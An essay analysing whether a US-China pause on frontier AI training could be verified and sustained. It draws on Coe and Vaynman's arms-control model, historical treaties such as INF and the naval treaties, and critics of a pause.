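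In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that inspections would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk and would be unlikely to catch a country that cheated.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman think this conflict between checking and secrecy is the main reason why rivals so rarely limit their weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. If the monitoring state can see enough by itself, with spies and satellites, the two can make a deal without inspectors. Leaving out a term for impatience, the condition for the first state to comply is

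[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is how much better off the cheating state is with the new weapons than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming.

Suppose S is 4, G is 20 and k is 0.5. If arming has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the monitoring state needs a 31 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 84 percent. Weapons that a country can build quickly are therefore much harder to limit.

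When spies and satellites can't detect cheating reliably, a state has to admit inspectors, who may also learn things that would help in a war. If they learn too much, the monitoring state will do better to attack or outbuild its rival than to keep the deal. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating without endangering the inspected state. If no level of access does both, the two states won't reach a deal.

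One surprising result is that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however much the state stood to gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, a cheating state would get no more of a head start than it would have had in an open race. On this account, a government that expects AI to bring world domination might still accept a pause, provided that inspections were thorough and revealed only whether it was complying.

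The interwar powers also tried to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so spies were not enough to verify compliance, and France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because its ministers feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies its forces had, which would have made its promise to defend France look worthless.

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. He had good reason to keep inspectors out, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

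The INF Treaty succeeded because the two sides agreed on narrower inspections. The United States had first proposed access "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors access to fewer places. At Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union also assembled permitted missiles, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones.

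Coe and Vaynman support their theory with evidence from very different periods, and the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. But the theory is mainly about whether governments make a deal. It explains less about why Japan left the naval treaties, a decision Coe and Vaynman attribute to political change.

### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

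A data centre inspected for forbidden training may also contain model weights, unpublished training methods, customers' data and military work. Even a tour of the cooling plant and power supply would help someone plan sabotage.

Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that the problem should be milder in the United States, where private companies own the data centres and journalists report on them, than in China, where the government conceals more. But American companies know more about training frontier models, so they have more to lose from a visit by their rivals. A Chinese inspector who read Anthropic's work logs could learn methods that would otherwise take Chinese researchers many months to find. A secret Chinese project could use those methods during the pause, and every Chinese company could use them afterwards.

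The Cold War superpowers would not accept near-total access for each other's inspectors, even for medium-range missiles. This is a serious problem for Whole-Lab Inspection, the plan to put American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies. AI Frontiers argues that, with "enough political will", verification tools that protect secrets would be welcome but are not a prerequisite. That is probably right about detecting violations, but the political will would have to include a willingness to show a rival nearly everything. Tools that protect secrets may matter more for getting both countries to admit inspectors than for catching violations.

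Gan's calculation in *Agreements Have a Clock* counts only the resources that monitoring requires and, as the paper acknowledges, leaves out the danger of exposing secrets. Governments with secrets to protect may be unwilling to accept inspection even before the limit of about 19 months in the paper's main example.

The INF solution suggests that inspectors could count chips as they leave a packaging plant, much as inspectors at Votkinsk monitored missiles leaving the factory. This would reveal much less than reading a company's messages. In data centres, devices could measure the traffic between groups of chips without recording its content. A neutral agency could also do the inspecting and report only whether each side was complying, but both governments would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it, and Iraq's experience would give them reason to doubt that. Military data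 centres would still be the hardest to inspect. The Iran deal gave inspectors thorough access to civilian nuclear plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

The hardwired pause would reduce the need for access in another way. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could then have easily spotted violations, since any vehicle would have been one, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A ban on training chips would work the same way, because merely having such a chip would be a violation. It would cost much less than a ban on motor vehicles, though the cost would still be high.

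### How an AI pause compares

| Agreement | How visible a violation is | Time needed to break out | Civilian value given up | Main parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | High: ships in open yards | Years | Almost none | 5 |
| SALT I | High for silos, low for warheads | Months to years | Almost none | 2 |
| INF Treaty | Low for mobile missiles without inspectors | Months to years | None | 2 |
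| NPT | High for reactors, lower for small enrichment plants | Months to years | Some, though nuclear power is allowed | About 190 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very low | Weeks to months | Little, because medical research is allowed | Almost 190 |
| AI pause | High for the largest data centres, low for scattered chips, very low for new methods | Perhaps months to years, shrinking as compute and methods improve | Very high | 2 at first, more later |

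An AI pause would at first roughly resemble the naval treaties in how visible cheating would be and how long breakout would take, because a cheat would need a great many chips for a long time. As training methods improved, it would come to resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, which can be violated in a small, ordinary-looking laboratory. The small number of parties would help, at least at the start. Gan points out that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake, as two leading AI powers would in a pause.

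The greatest difference between AI and the weapons limited by past agreements is AI's civilian value. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that governments want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. Giving up battleships saved money, but giving up better AI would cost companies and consumers a great deal, and many of them would ask for an exception.

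How easily a limit can be verified also depends on where governments set it. Coe and Vaynman explain that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance less when the other side already has a hundred. By the same logic, a pause would be much easier to verify well short of any dangerous capability, where one more secret training run would not be decisive, than at the edge of automated AI research.

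### The critics' case

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejects the comparison with nuclear treaties, citing the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five countries had nuclear weapons when the treaty began, and four more have acquired them since. The article attributes most nuclear restraint to American power, because allies who trusted the United States to defend them had little need for their own bombs. Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and most South Koreans now want their country to have nuclear weapons.

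The number of countries that have acquired nuclear weapons is weaker evidence against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than it seems. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and Israel probably had a usable bomb before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

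The article's point about American power is harder to answer. Nobody can say how much of the restraint came from the treaty and how much from alliances, and the two often worked together. In the 1970s the United States used its influence over South Korea to stop a nuclear weapons programme, and South Korea ratified the NPT. The United States has no such influence over China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs similarly argues that nuclear arms control is a good template for red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels, but that the leverage behind it does not carry over to AI.

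Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had already proposed a different source of leverage, allowing only countries that regulated frontier AI and accepted international checks to import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Access to chips would be a strong incentive for most countries, but a weaker one for China, which is building its own industry. Belfield also accepts that the case would be much less compelling if better algorithms or dispersed training made huge data centres unnecessary.

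The Free Beacon also argues that it is too late for a pause, because Chinese hackers have already used freely available models against Taiwanese government websites, and that no sane leader would give up cyber defences. A pause on training would leave existing defensive tools in place but stop them from improving, while attackers kept learning to use the models in circulation. The article's closing attack on unilateral disarmament concerns a bill to ban new AI computing capacity in the United States, so it does not apply to a joint pause.

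Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, objects more generally that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to keep the international order stable while China and Russia want to change it. The historian John Maurer gives reason to doubt this in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). He argues that successful limits have usually served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty variously wanted disarmament, stability or an American advantage. China and the United States could likewise join an AI pause for different reasons, China to stop the United States from pulling further ahead and the United States because it feared losing control of AI. The pause might end, however, if either country's reason no longer applied.

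CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. This seems right for a long pause. Neither superpower had to give up a profitable industry to sign SALT I, and a few extra missiles would not have won the Cold War for either. The view is less obviously right for the first year or two of a pause, when cheating would require a data centre big enough to see from space.

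### Why the treaties cannot give a success rate

The naval treaties show that hostile powers can spend more than a decade limiting a weapon they think decisive, at least when violations are large and take a long time to carry out. The INF Treaty shows that they can admit each other's inspectors if the access is narrow enough. Neither is evidence that they would accept such limits or inspections for something as valuable and easy to hide as a better way to train AI.

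The proportion of these treaties that lasted is a poor guide to the prospects for AI, because it leaves out the weapons that rivals considered limiting but never signed a treaty on. If rivals consider limits on 100 weapons, sign treaties on ten and keep eight of them, the success rate is 80 percent of the treaties but only 8 percent of the weapons considered. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that whether a deal can be enforced matters only once both sides are seriously open to one.

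Eichengreen and colleagues claim only that a pause would last once governments had properly implemented it, so signed treaties are the fairer comparison. But governments tend to sign treaties limiting things they can easily check or do not much want. Fear of AI might push them into a pause that is much harder to verify than those treaties, which might make it more likely to fail. People also disagree about what counts as success. The naval treaties, for example, halted battleship building for about 14 years, but Japan attacked Pearl Harbor within five years of their expiry.

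The best-known attempt to stop a decisive technology early never became a treaty. In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under international control and offered to give up its bombs once inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not accept the inspections. It tested its own bomb in 1949.
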